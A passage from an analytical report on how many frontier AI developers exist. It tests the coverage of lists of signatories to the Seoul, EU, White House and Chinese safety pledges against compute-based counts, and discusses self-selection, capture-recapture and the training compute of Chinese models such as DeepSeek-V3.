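The next table repeats the comparison with these standards and with several changes to the original twelve. Each cell gives coverage, in-scope share and overlap, in that order.

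| Standard for comparison | Seoul (%) | EU code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original twelve | 75 / 45 / 39 | 42 / 23 / 17 |
| Nine, without Aramco, Inflection and Mistral | 78 / 35 / 32 | 44 / 18 / 15 |
| Thirteen, with Microsoft added | 77 / 50 / 43 | 46 / 27 / 21 |
| Fourteen, with Microsoft and Amazon added | 79 / 55 / 48 | 50 / 32 / 24 |
| Seventeen, with five hypothetical newcomers that signed neither text | 53 / 45 / 32 | 29 / 23 / 15 |
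| Inflection merged into Microsoft | 75 / 47 / 41 | 50 / 27 / 21 |
| Future of Life Institute's nine | 78 / 35 / 32 | 56 / 23 / 19 |
| Epoch AI's five users of compute | 100 / 25 / 25 | 80 / 18 / 17 |
| The same five, without merging names | 40 / 10 / 9 | 40 / 9 / 8 |

The Seoul pledge has better coverage than the EU code in every row except the last. The EU code's in-scope share never exceeds about a third, even with Amazon and Microsoft counted as frontier developers. Both results are therefore fairly robust. Removing the three doubtful estimates barely changes coverage, but it lowers Seoul's in-scope share by ten percentage points because two of the three companies signed the Seoul pledge.

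Seoul's 75 per cent coverage is much less secure, because it depends on the date of the count. It would fall to 53 per cent if five more developers that signed neither text crossed the threshold. At least one such addition is quite likely, because Alibaba signed neither and was just below the threshold in Epoch AI's data.

The age of the Seoul list matters less. The original sixteen signatories, listed in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, have 67 per cent coverage and a 50 per cent in-scope share. Of the four additions that MLex reported, only NVIDIA is in the compute-based count, so the longer list covers one more developer but also adds three names outside the count.

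The last row shows coverage when an analyst matches only identical names. Epoch AI's five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, while the UK government's list has Google, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic match exactly, so Seoul's coverage drops from 100 to 40 per cent. Merging companies too readily also distorts coverage. Treating Inflection as part of Microsoft raises the EU code's coverage from 42 to 50 per cent, although it only changes which company an old model is attributed to.

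### Why capture-recapture does not work

Since every list is incomplete, it is tempting to estimate the number of developers missing from all of them. Biologists do something similar with fish. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch of 80 fish and find that 20 have marks. A quarter of the second catch is marked. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the others, a quarter of the fish in the lake are marked too, so the lake holds about 400. Researchers use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate hidden groups of people from two incomplete lists:

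population ≈ names on list A × names on list B ÷ shared names

Applied to the lists of AI developers, the formula gives three conflicting answers:

| Lists | Calculation | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul and EU code | 20 × 22 ÷ 9 | 49 |
| Seoul and compute | 20 × 12 ÷ 9 | 27 |
| EU code and compute | 22 × 12 ÷ 5 | 53 |

The formula assumes that every company on either list belongs to the population being counted. But Pleias and Samsung are not in the compute-based count, and including companies like them lengthens the lists and raises the estimate. The figure of 49 can't be the number of frontier developers, because most of the names used to calculate it belong to other kinds of company.

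Removing those names exposes another problem. Nine of the Seoul signatories and five of the EU code's are in the compute-based count, and all five are among the nine. The formula then gives:

9 × 5 ÷ 5 = 9

The estimate has fallen from 49 to nine, fewer than the twelve organisations already counted. Because every qualifying company on the EU list is also on the Seoul list, the calculation treats the Seoul list as complete and so omits Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei.

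This happens because the lists are not independent. If signing one text had no connection with signing the other, about 75 per cent of the EU code's five qualifying signatories, or three to four companies, would also be on the Seoul list, but all five are. Companies that sign one voluntary text are probably more willing to sign another, and some developers had little chance of appearing on either list. With so few names, one or two extra matches are enough to push the estimate below the known total.

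Adding the compute-based count as a third list doesn't solve this. It is the only list based on whether an organisation has passed 10^25 FLOP, so it already includes every confirmed member of the population. The two signatory lists can therefore only suggest developers it may have missed, such as Amazon, whose training compute someone would then have to estimate.

The method also needs correct matches and a population that stays the same between the two lists. If an analyst failed to match Zhipu with Z.ai and xAI with SpaceXAI, the Seoul and compute-based lists would share seven names, and the estimate would rise from 27 to 34. The population has also changed, since the Seoul list dates mostly from May 2024 and the EU list from September 2026.

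Capture-recapture would work better if two teams searched separately for models above 10^25 FLOP, one starting from chip purchases, for example, and the other from leaderboards. If each team found twelve developers and ten were on both lists, the formula would give 12 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 14, which is the number the two teams had already found between them. This estimate would probably still be too low, because both teams would easily find the famous developers and both might miss one that had never announced its model.

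## Allowing for the fact that companies choose to sign

The overlap between the Seoul and EU signatories reflects a wider problem with such lists. Companies sign when it suits them, which statisticians call self-selection, so whole kinds of company can be missing while others are overrepresented. If companies signed at random, a list of signatories would still be too short, but it would contain roughly the right mix of companies. Gathering more signatures doesn't fix the problem if the same kinds of company keep signing.

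### Being asked and saying yes

A company gets onto a signatory list in two steps:

chance of being on the list = chance of being asked × chance of agreeing once asked

Suppose a summit host asks 80 per cent of frontier developers to sign a pledge, and 75 per cent of those agree. The list of signatories then covers 60 per cent of all frontier developers. It would cover the same share if the host asked only 60 per cent and they all agreed. The two lists could look identical, but in the first case an analyst should look for both developers that refused and developers the host overlooked, and in the second only for those the host overlooked.

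Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei are the only developers in the compute-based count that did not sign the Seoul pledge. It is unclear whether they declined or were never invited.

The European Commission said it would invite every provider with existing or planned operations on the EU market to sign the EU code, so there was almost no selection by invitation. A developer with no plans to sell its models there has little reason to respond, but Meta clearly chose not to sign.

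Hosts can also adjust a text to suit the companies they want to sign it. The White House did so with its voluntary commitments in 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The version that seven companies signed in July covered models more powerful than the best in the industry. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Any developer can meet the second definition by improving on its last model, so a signature on the later version is weaker evidence that a company is near the frontier.

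A White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a much shorter list of signatories. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All six are in the compute-based count, so the in-scope share is 100 per cent, but coverage is only 50 per cent. It is unclear whom else the White House asked, so Microsoft may be absent because it was not asked or because it chose not to sign.

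### Why a company would sign or refuse

The main benefit of signing the EU code is an easier way to show compliance with the AI Act. For the code's first year, the Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They have some influence over the rules, because the Commission will send them proposed updates to the code to consider. A company may also sign because it wants customers and investors to see it as responsible or as a leading developer. That motive is plausible but hard to document, since few companies would admit to it.

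But a company that signs gives regulators and critics a detailed standard to hold it to, and following the code costs money. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* quotes CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, as saying the code's requirements are disproportionate. Some companies may refuse for political reasons, for instance because they want the underlying law changed and don't want to appear to endorse it.

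Small and large companies have different reasons for and against signing. LINAGORA signed the code although its Lucie-7B model is far below the EU threshold. Signing helps it comply with the transparency and copyright rules, which apply to it anyway, and it can skip the safety chapter. A developer of systemic-risk models has much more work under that chapter, but it can also afford lawyers to design its own way of complying.

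One would therefore expect the EU list to include many small companies that sell in Europe, and to lack some very large developers and most of those whose market is elsewhere. It does, but this is easy to predict after seeing the list, so the reasons companies gave for their decisions are a useful further test.

### What the companies said

Anthropic said that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, values it said it had long held. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced the company's decision to sign alongside a programme to expand in Europe, and noted that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers. This fits the idea that signing appeals to companies with a lot of European business.

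Google signed despite serious reservations. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. In the statement quoted by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said that part of the Act and the code promoted AI safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". Companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains, and xAI has lost it for the two chapters it left out. Its half-signature also matters for counting. An analyst who includes only full signatories will drop the developer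 of the largest known training run, and the EU list's coverage will fall from 42 to 33 per cent.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports a statement of 18 July 2025 by Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures going far beyond the AI Act, and that it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them.

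The Commission says the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. That is legally correct, since nobody has to sign. But it doesn't fully answer Meta's objection, because the code could recommend more than a court would require, and the Commission checks signatories against the code. Meta never argued that its models were too small for the rules to apply, which matters more for a headcount.

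Google, xAI and Meta made similar complaints, but Google signed everything, xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed nothing. Membership of the lobby group isn't a good guide to who signed either. According to Agence Europe, CCIA Europe represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple, among others, and of these four only Amazon and Google signed.

### Meta's other decisions

Meta is not a company that refuses every pledge.

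| Date | Voluntary text or scheme | Meta's decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Signed |
| 2024 | EU AI Pact, an earlier pledge | Stayed out |
| July 2025 | EU code for general-purpose AI | Refused |
| June 2026 | US government review of new models | Had not joined |
| By August 2026 | EU code on labelling AI-generated content | Signed |
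| September 2026 | White House accord | Signed |

Legal exposure explains part of this pattern. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, whereas the same companies face fines in the EU. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Meta therefore risked little by signing it.

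But the labelling code also helps companies comply with the AI Act, and Meta signed that one. De Biase (2026), in the Italian commentary *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, interprets this as a sign that Meta had come to see the European scheme as sensible. Meta may instead have found labelling easier to accept than the other code's rules on copyright and safety. Government pressure may also play a part. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

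Meta had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by July 2024, a year before it refused to sign the EU code, so its later decisions about signing do not reflect any change in whether it should be counted as a frontier developer.

Other large companies have explained less. The Express Tribune's *Tech giants Apple and Meta refuse to sign* reports that Meta did not rule out joining the AI Pact later and that Apple had said little about its refusal. NVIDIA does not seem to have explained publicly why it isn't on the EU code's list. It signed the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, so it has no general objection to voluntary pledges.

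### Whether signing predicts conduct

If signatories reliably did what they promised, a signature would at least be useful evidence of how a company behaves. Wang and colleagues tested this for the 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the text of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers bounties to people who report flaws. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

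The average score was 53 per cent, and companies ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights (a trained model's parameters) from theft. A low score may partly reflect secrecy. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company that guards its weights well may prefer not to describe how.

The table compares groups of signatories. Its last two rows combine Wang and colleagues' scores with Epoch AI's list of developers above 10^25 FLOP.

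| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Not members | 10 | 41% |
| In the compute-based count | 6 | about 66% |
| Not in the compute-based count | 10 | about 46% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety. Early signatories and Forum members both score well, but they are almost the same companies. The six members are all the July 2023 signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for the companies that signed in September. The data therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from whatever else the six have in common, such as size.

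Frontier developers score higher on average, but a company's score is a poor way to identify frontier developers. NVIDIA and Salesforce both scored 50 per cent, and Inflection scored the same as Palantir. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks for watermarking, which is one reason 14 of the 16 had a perfect score on that commitment.

The study scored only signatories, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. That would require comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or comparing each company before and after it signed. Companies may mostly pledge to do what they already do. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the 2026 accord's signatories were already taking, or had already promised, some of its steps.

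The record on the Seoul commitments is similarly mixed, since only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index allows a rough comparison with companies that never signed. Five of the seven signatories it graded had published a framework, while neither of the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, is known to have done so. But country explains this difference at least as well as signing does, because both non-signatories are Chinese, and so is Zhipu, a signatory that had not published a framework either.

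Signing the EU code is no better a guide. Meta refused to sign it but has published a framework, while Mistral signed it but hasn't published one.

### When nearly everyone signs

Self-selection may matter little if almost every large Western developer signs. Of the twelve organisations in the compute-based count, eight are based in North America or Europe and four in China or Saudi Arabia.

| List | Western developers included (of 8) | Others included (of 4) |
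|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 8 | 1 |
| EU code | 5 | 0 |
| White House accord of 2026 | 6 | 0 |

The reply holds for Seoul if the question is which Western organisations had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, because the list includes all eight. But counting all 13 Western signatories would overstate the number, since it would include Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Magic and Microsoft, which had not passed that threshold. A high acceptance rate means that fewer qualifying companies are missing from the list, but it doesn't keep other companies off it.

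The reply is much weaker for the EU code, which three of the eight companies did not sign. Inflection had lost most of its staff by then, but Meta and NVIDIA are major omissions. The reply fails on every list if the count covers the whole world, because Zhipu is the only one of the four other developers that signed any of the three lists.

Companies may also be most willing to sign when signing burdens them least. The Seoul commitments have no legal force, whereas the EU code is closely tied to a law with fines, and fewer of the Western developers signed it. This pattern is tentative because there are so few lists, and outside pressure can offset it. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If companies did feel forced, the EU list is more complete than it would have been if they had chosen freely, but only for companies that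 need access to the European market.

### Correcting a list

Survey researchers often correct for people who don't respond by giving more weight to those who do. If frontier developers had a 50 per cent chance of signing the EU code, each of the five signatories in the compute-based count would stand for two developers, and the estimated total would be ten. But nobody knows the true chance. Using the observed rate of five out of twelve just gives back the count of twelve used to calculate that rate. Weighting also can't represent a kind of company that never signs.

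Correcting the names directly is better. The EU code's list has 22 names. Removing the 15 with no good evidence of a model near the threshold leaves Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Adding the developers in the compute-based count that didn't sign (Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA and Zhipu) gives 14 names, with Amazon and Microsoft marked as uncertain. Only half of the 14 were on the original list, so the result depends mostly on the compute estimates, and the signatures mainly supply candidates to check.

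A separate column should record what is known about each company's decision. For the EU code, Meta publicly refused to sign, xAI signed one chapter, and NVIDIA's reasons are unknown. For Seoul, the column should note that it is unclear whether anyone asked Aramco to sign. These notes make it easier to update the list if a company changes its mind, as Meta may yet do.

A missing name is not evidence that a company is behind the frontier, since seven of the twelve developers in the compute-based count are not on the EU code's list.

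## Finding the Chinese developers

Chinese companies are nearly absent from the international lists. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MLex reported in February 2025 that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. The European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories to the EU code includes no Chinese company. All six signatories of that month's White House accord are American.

China has many more leading developers than that. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, chose nine for a review of safety testing described in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). They are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (Zhipu). Seven of the nine have signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. Huawei, which is not one of the nine but is in the compute-based count with ByteDance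 and Zhipu, hasn't signed them either.

### The commitments of December 2024

Most of the missing names are on a Chinese list. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), with 17 initial signatories. The alliance is a trade body that had 1,439 member organisations in February 2026, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Singer explains that China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and that CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments.

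Eight of the 17 signatories appear in SemiAnalysis's list of nine or in the compute-based count: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. The other nine signatories are 01.AI, 360, Ant Group, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime. Moonshot AI and StepFun did not sign.

The English text translates the companies' legal names literally, so an analyst who searches it for these names will miss several. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

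The promises resemble Seoul's closely enough that Singer thinks the earlier text directly inspired them, but they are weaker on the points that matter most in a safety framework.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | AI models in general, with particular attention to large ones |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
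| If a model exceeds them | In the extreme case, do not develop or deploy it | No equivalent promise |
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Have experts attack the model before each release or update |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety measures and the model's limitations, with no deadline |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
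| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Two of the six commitments |

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI. He still describes the two texts as evidence of a surprising consensus among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project (2025), a research group on Chinese media and politics, disagrees, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

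This disagreement affects what we can infer about a company's conduct from its signature more than it affects a headcount. For counting, the main weakness is that the Chinese text applies to AI models of any size, so a phone company with a customer-service chatbot could sign it and have commitments to meet. Only three of the 17 signatories, or 18 per cent, are in the compute-based count (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), but the list includes every Chinese developer in that count.

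### Later versions and other pacts

The list does not seem to have grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 17 companies in early 2025, and China Daily still gave that number in February 2026.

Whether the text changed is disputed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that Chinese institutions restated the commitments at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, and that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented under the article that this is highly misleading. According to the reader, the document was the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet been asked to sign, and DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises.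 If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means nothing. Either way, DeepSeek signed the 2024 text, and there is no evidence that it withdrew.

Since then, Chinese organisations have produced several pacts about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Date | Subject | Organiser | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Safety of agents | AI Industry Alliance | 13 companies |
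| July 2026 | Agents and personal data | China Internet Association | 31 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Volcengine |
| November 2026 | Development of agents | CAICT | 20 organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi |

The figures come from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, TechNode (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Volcengine is another name for ByteDance's Volcano Engine, so ByteDance is on the July list. These pacts should not be merged with the 2024 list, because a company can build agents on someone else's model. The November text also includes promises about making agents work together and bringing them into factories, which have little to do with training large models.

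Singer points out that the alliance's recommendations and pledge of 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore sign to prepare for regulation, or to stay on good terms with the ministry that will help write it. This probably makes refusals rarer than they were for the EU code, and the list of signatories more complete, at least among the companies the alliance asked.

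### The register of AI services

China also has an official register that is much longer than any list of signatories. Rules from July 2023 require developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024 compares the process to licensing, with tests for prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302.

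Registration is compulsory, so this list avoids the self-selection that distorts signatory lists. It still can't be used to count frontier developers, because organizations must register when they offer a service to the public, whatever the size of the model. A bank has to register a small chatbot, but a laboratory doesn't have to register a very large model that it trains and keeps for internal research.

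The register also counts services rather than companies, and one company can have several. Even if each of SemiAnalysis's nine companies had ten services on the register at the end of 2024, other organisations would account for 212 of the 302 entries. Combining entries from the same corporate group would give the number of companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public, most of them far from the frontier. The register could still help find little-known companies whose models someone should then examine.

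### DeepSeek-V3 and the two thresholds

DeepSeek is the hardest Chinese developer to classify by compute. Its V3 model came out in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, drew worldwide attention a month later. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. By DeepSeek's account, it went through 14.8 trillion tokens in the main training run:

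6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would put DeepSeek at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

The hardware method supports the lower figure. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same rated speed. At 33 per cent utilisation:

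(2.79 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of the rated speed is within the usual range, so the two sets of figures are consistent. But both come from DeepSeek, and neither includes its earlier experiments.

The European Commission's broader definition of training compute is very unlikely to push V3 over the threshold. The gap is 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so a model the size of V3 would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens of private synthetic data to close the gap, six times as much text as V3 was trained on. R1 probably stayed below the threshold too. To reach it, R1's additional training would have needed twice as much compute as V3's main run, which used about 2,000 chips for nearly two months.

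V3 is therefore not presumed to pose systemic risk, and DeepSeek had no duty to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. The Commission could still designate the model, but the criterion of 10,000 registered business users would be awkward to apply, because companies can download V3 and run it on their own computers without registering with anyone.

DeepSeek's success has also raised doubts about the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, links that success to the question of whether the Commission should revise the compute figure. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that European officials told the think tank they feared other companies would cut corners on safety to release similar models quickly.

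Training a successor with twice the active parameters on twice the tokens would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That would exceed the EU threshold, and DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission before the main training run began. To reach California's threshold, DeepSeek would have to increase both numbers about five and a half times, to roughly 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion tokens.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is more likely than not to be above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and very unlikely to be above California's. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters. If the same share is active for each token as in DeepSeek's V3, about 5.5 per cent, or 154 billion parameters, Kimi K3 would reach the EU threshold after training on 10.8 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. If only 2 per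 cent are active, it would take about 30 trillion tokens, which is a lot but no more than Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1.

### Whether the laws reach a company in China

The AI Act applies to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot because they upload models for anyone to download. European companies also use these models. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software and that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 per cent by moving to DeepSeek-V3.

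The Act's requirements depend on the model. CSIS explains that a developer that releases a model under an open-source licence need not draw up the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. This exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. Huxiu's article says that any frontier Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters is subject to the full systemic-risk duties, but the Act contains no such rule. An analyst who relied on the article would put DeepSeek on the EU's derived roster because of V3, even though V3's compute is far below the threshold.

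There is little public evidence that Chinese developers are complying. None has signed the code, and none is known to have notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model, although notifications are confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that five companies, none of them Chinese, published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models that its nine companies had released since 2021, and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The companies may have run tests privately, and most of these releases were probably too small or too old to come under the Act's safety rules, so the figures show that the companies disclose little but don't establish that they broke the law.

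The AI Office treats Chinese companies as within its reach. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* describes an internal document that says the office was monitoring DeepSeek closely over concerns including government surveillance and military use. Fortune (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor American and Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. However, the Commission cannot fine the provider of a model as old as V3 until August 2027, and ordering a company to withdraw an open model does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

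SB 53 also applies to companies in China, but none is known to have used 10^26 operations on a model. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent easily pass the revenue test. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, but its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count because the two are affiliates. California would find it easier to collect a penalty from Alibaba, which does business in the United States, than from DeepSeek. The first real evidence may come from New York's list of companies that have filed disclosure statements, though a Chinese developer missing from the list could be below the threshold or could have ignored the law.

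### A combined roster

Putting these sources together gives ten Chinese candidates. The table includes SemiAnalysis's nine companies and adds Huawei.

| Developer | Seoul | Chinese commitments of 2024 | Evidence on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | No | Yes | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Huawei | No | Yes | Slightly above 10^25 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Above 10^25 |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Probably above 10^25 since July 2026 |
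| Alibaba | No | Yes | 7.9 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B in 2024 |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 in 2024 |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Not in the compute-based count |
| Baidu, Tencent | No | Yes | Not in the compute-based count |
| StepFun | No | No | Not in the compute-based count |

01.AI signed both texts, but the table omits it because SemiAnalysis did not choose it and no estimate puts it above the threshold. Some of the ten companies share investors. MLex describes MiniMax as backed by Alibaba and Tencent, and Singer calls Moonshot an Alibaba-sponsored start-up. Neither description implies control, so each company has its own row.

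How much this changes the total depends on whether developers are counted by compute or by capability. By compute alone, three Chinese developers still clearly qualify, Moonshot probably does too, and Alibaba is close behind. By capability, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all have a strong claim. Singer named all three in January 2025 as makers of models that competed with leading American ones, and Huxiu's article lists their models, along with Zhipu's, among those that Western companies have begun to use. Adding these three to the compute-based count raises it from twelve to fifteen. Adding all seven Chinese candidates not already counted raises it to nineteen, but the case for Baidu, MiniMax, StepFun and Tencent depends mostly on SemiAnalysis's choice of companies.

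The next table shows the coverage of each list under these three totals.

| List | Twelve developers | Fifteen | Nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 75% | 60% | 53% |
| EU code | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| Chinese commitments | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Seoul and Chinese commitments together | 92% | 87% | 84% |

Combining the Seoul list with the Chinese one makes by far the most difference. Of the fifteen developers, only Aramco and Moonshot had signed neither text, which supports Singer's observation that most makers of powerful models had signed one or the other. However, more than half of the 34 names on the combined list are still overcoverage. The totals of fifteen and nineteen also slightly favor Chinese developers, who are counted on capability, while all others must pass 10^25 FLOP.

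### Why so few signed abroad

A lack of invitations explains at most some of the absences. Some Chinese companies were approached about the Seoul commitments, and the EU code is open to any provider. Of the three, the White House accord is the most likely to have not invited Chinese developers, since the Trump administration probably wouldn't have asked them to a signing ceremony.

Training compute explains even less about which developers signed. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code sets a minimum amount of compute for signatories. ByteDance and Huawei had passed 10^25 FLOP and signed neither, while 01.AI and MiniMax signed in Seoul although they weren't known to have passed it. DeepSeek's low compute is a good explanation for why it is missing from the lists based on legal thresholds, but not for why it is missing from the lists of signatories.

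The role of the Chinese government is harder to judge. Huxiu's article argues that signing European codes to win customers could put developers in conflict with China's limits on sending frontier model weights abroad, while staying out means higher compliance costs and no say in the rules. China has since introduced new export controls on AI. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says in its headline that they are not the end of open-weight models. These controls are too recent to explain companies' decisions in 2024 and 2025, and three companies signed in Seoul without visible trouble at home.

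Political custom may have mattered more than any formal restriction. Singer describes a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international text before joining the original. In 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Park declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern, since both signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and were on the Seoul list by 7 February 2025. But 14 other companies signed the Chinese text and never joined the Seoul list, so the custom can explain a delay better than a two-year absence.

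Reluctance to sign is the most convincing explanation for the Chinese developers' absence from the EU code. The separate code on labelling AI-generated content has no safety chapter, yet Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among its signatories. The only Chinese-owned company it names is Lenovo, which mainly sells computers. So the developers' objection can't be only to the rules on systemic risk. They already have European users without signing anything, and signing would commit them to disclosing more than they usually do. The three that signed in Seoul have not published the safety frameworks they promised there.

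## Tracking who joins and leaves from 2023 onward

Governments have been collecting AI companies' signatures on safety pledges since 2023, which is long enough to look for changes over time. Even an incomplete list of signatories could show whether the number of frontier developers is growing, but only if companies join and leave the list because of what they train. In that case, if the list always missed the same third of frontier developers, a rise from eight names to twelve would still show growth.

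Changes in a list of signatories often don't reflect changes in who is developing frontier AI. A company may leave a list for unrelated reasons. A new pledge may attract different companies, so comparing it with an older one can suggest departures that never happened. A signatory may also stop training large models but remain on the list.

### The White House pledges of 2023 and 2024

The oldest roster comes from the Biden administration. In May 2023 it invited the chief executives of four companies it described as at the forefront of AI: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 21 July it had voluntary commitments from these four, Amazon, Inflection and Meta, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an unofficial copy of the announcement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional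 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists those that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

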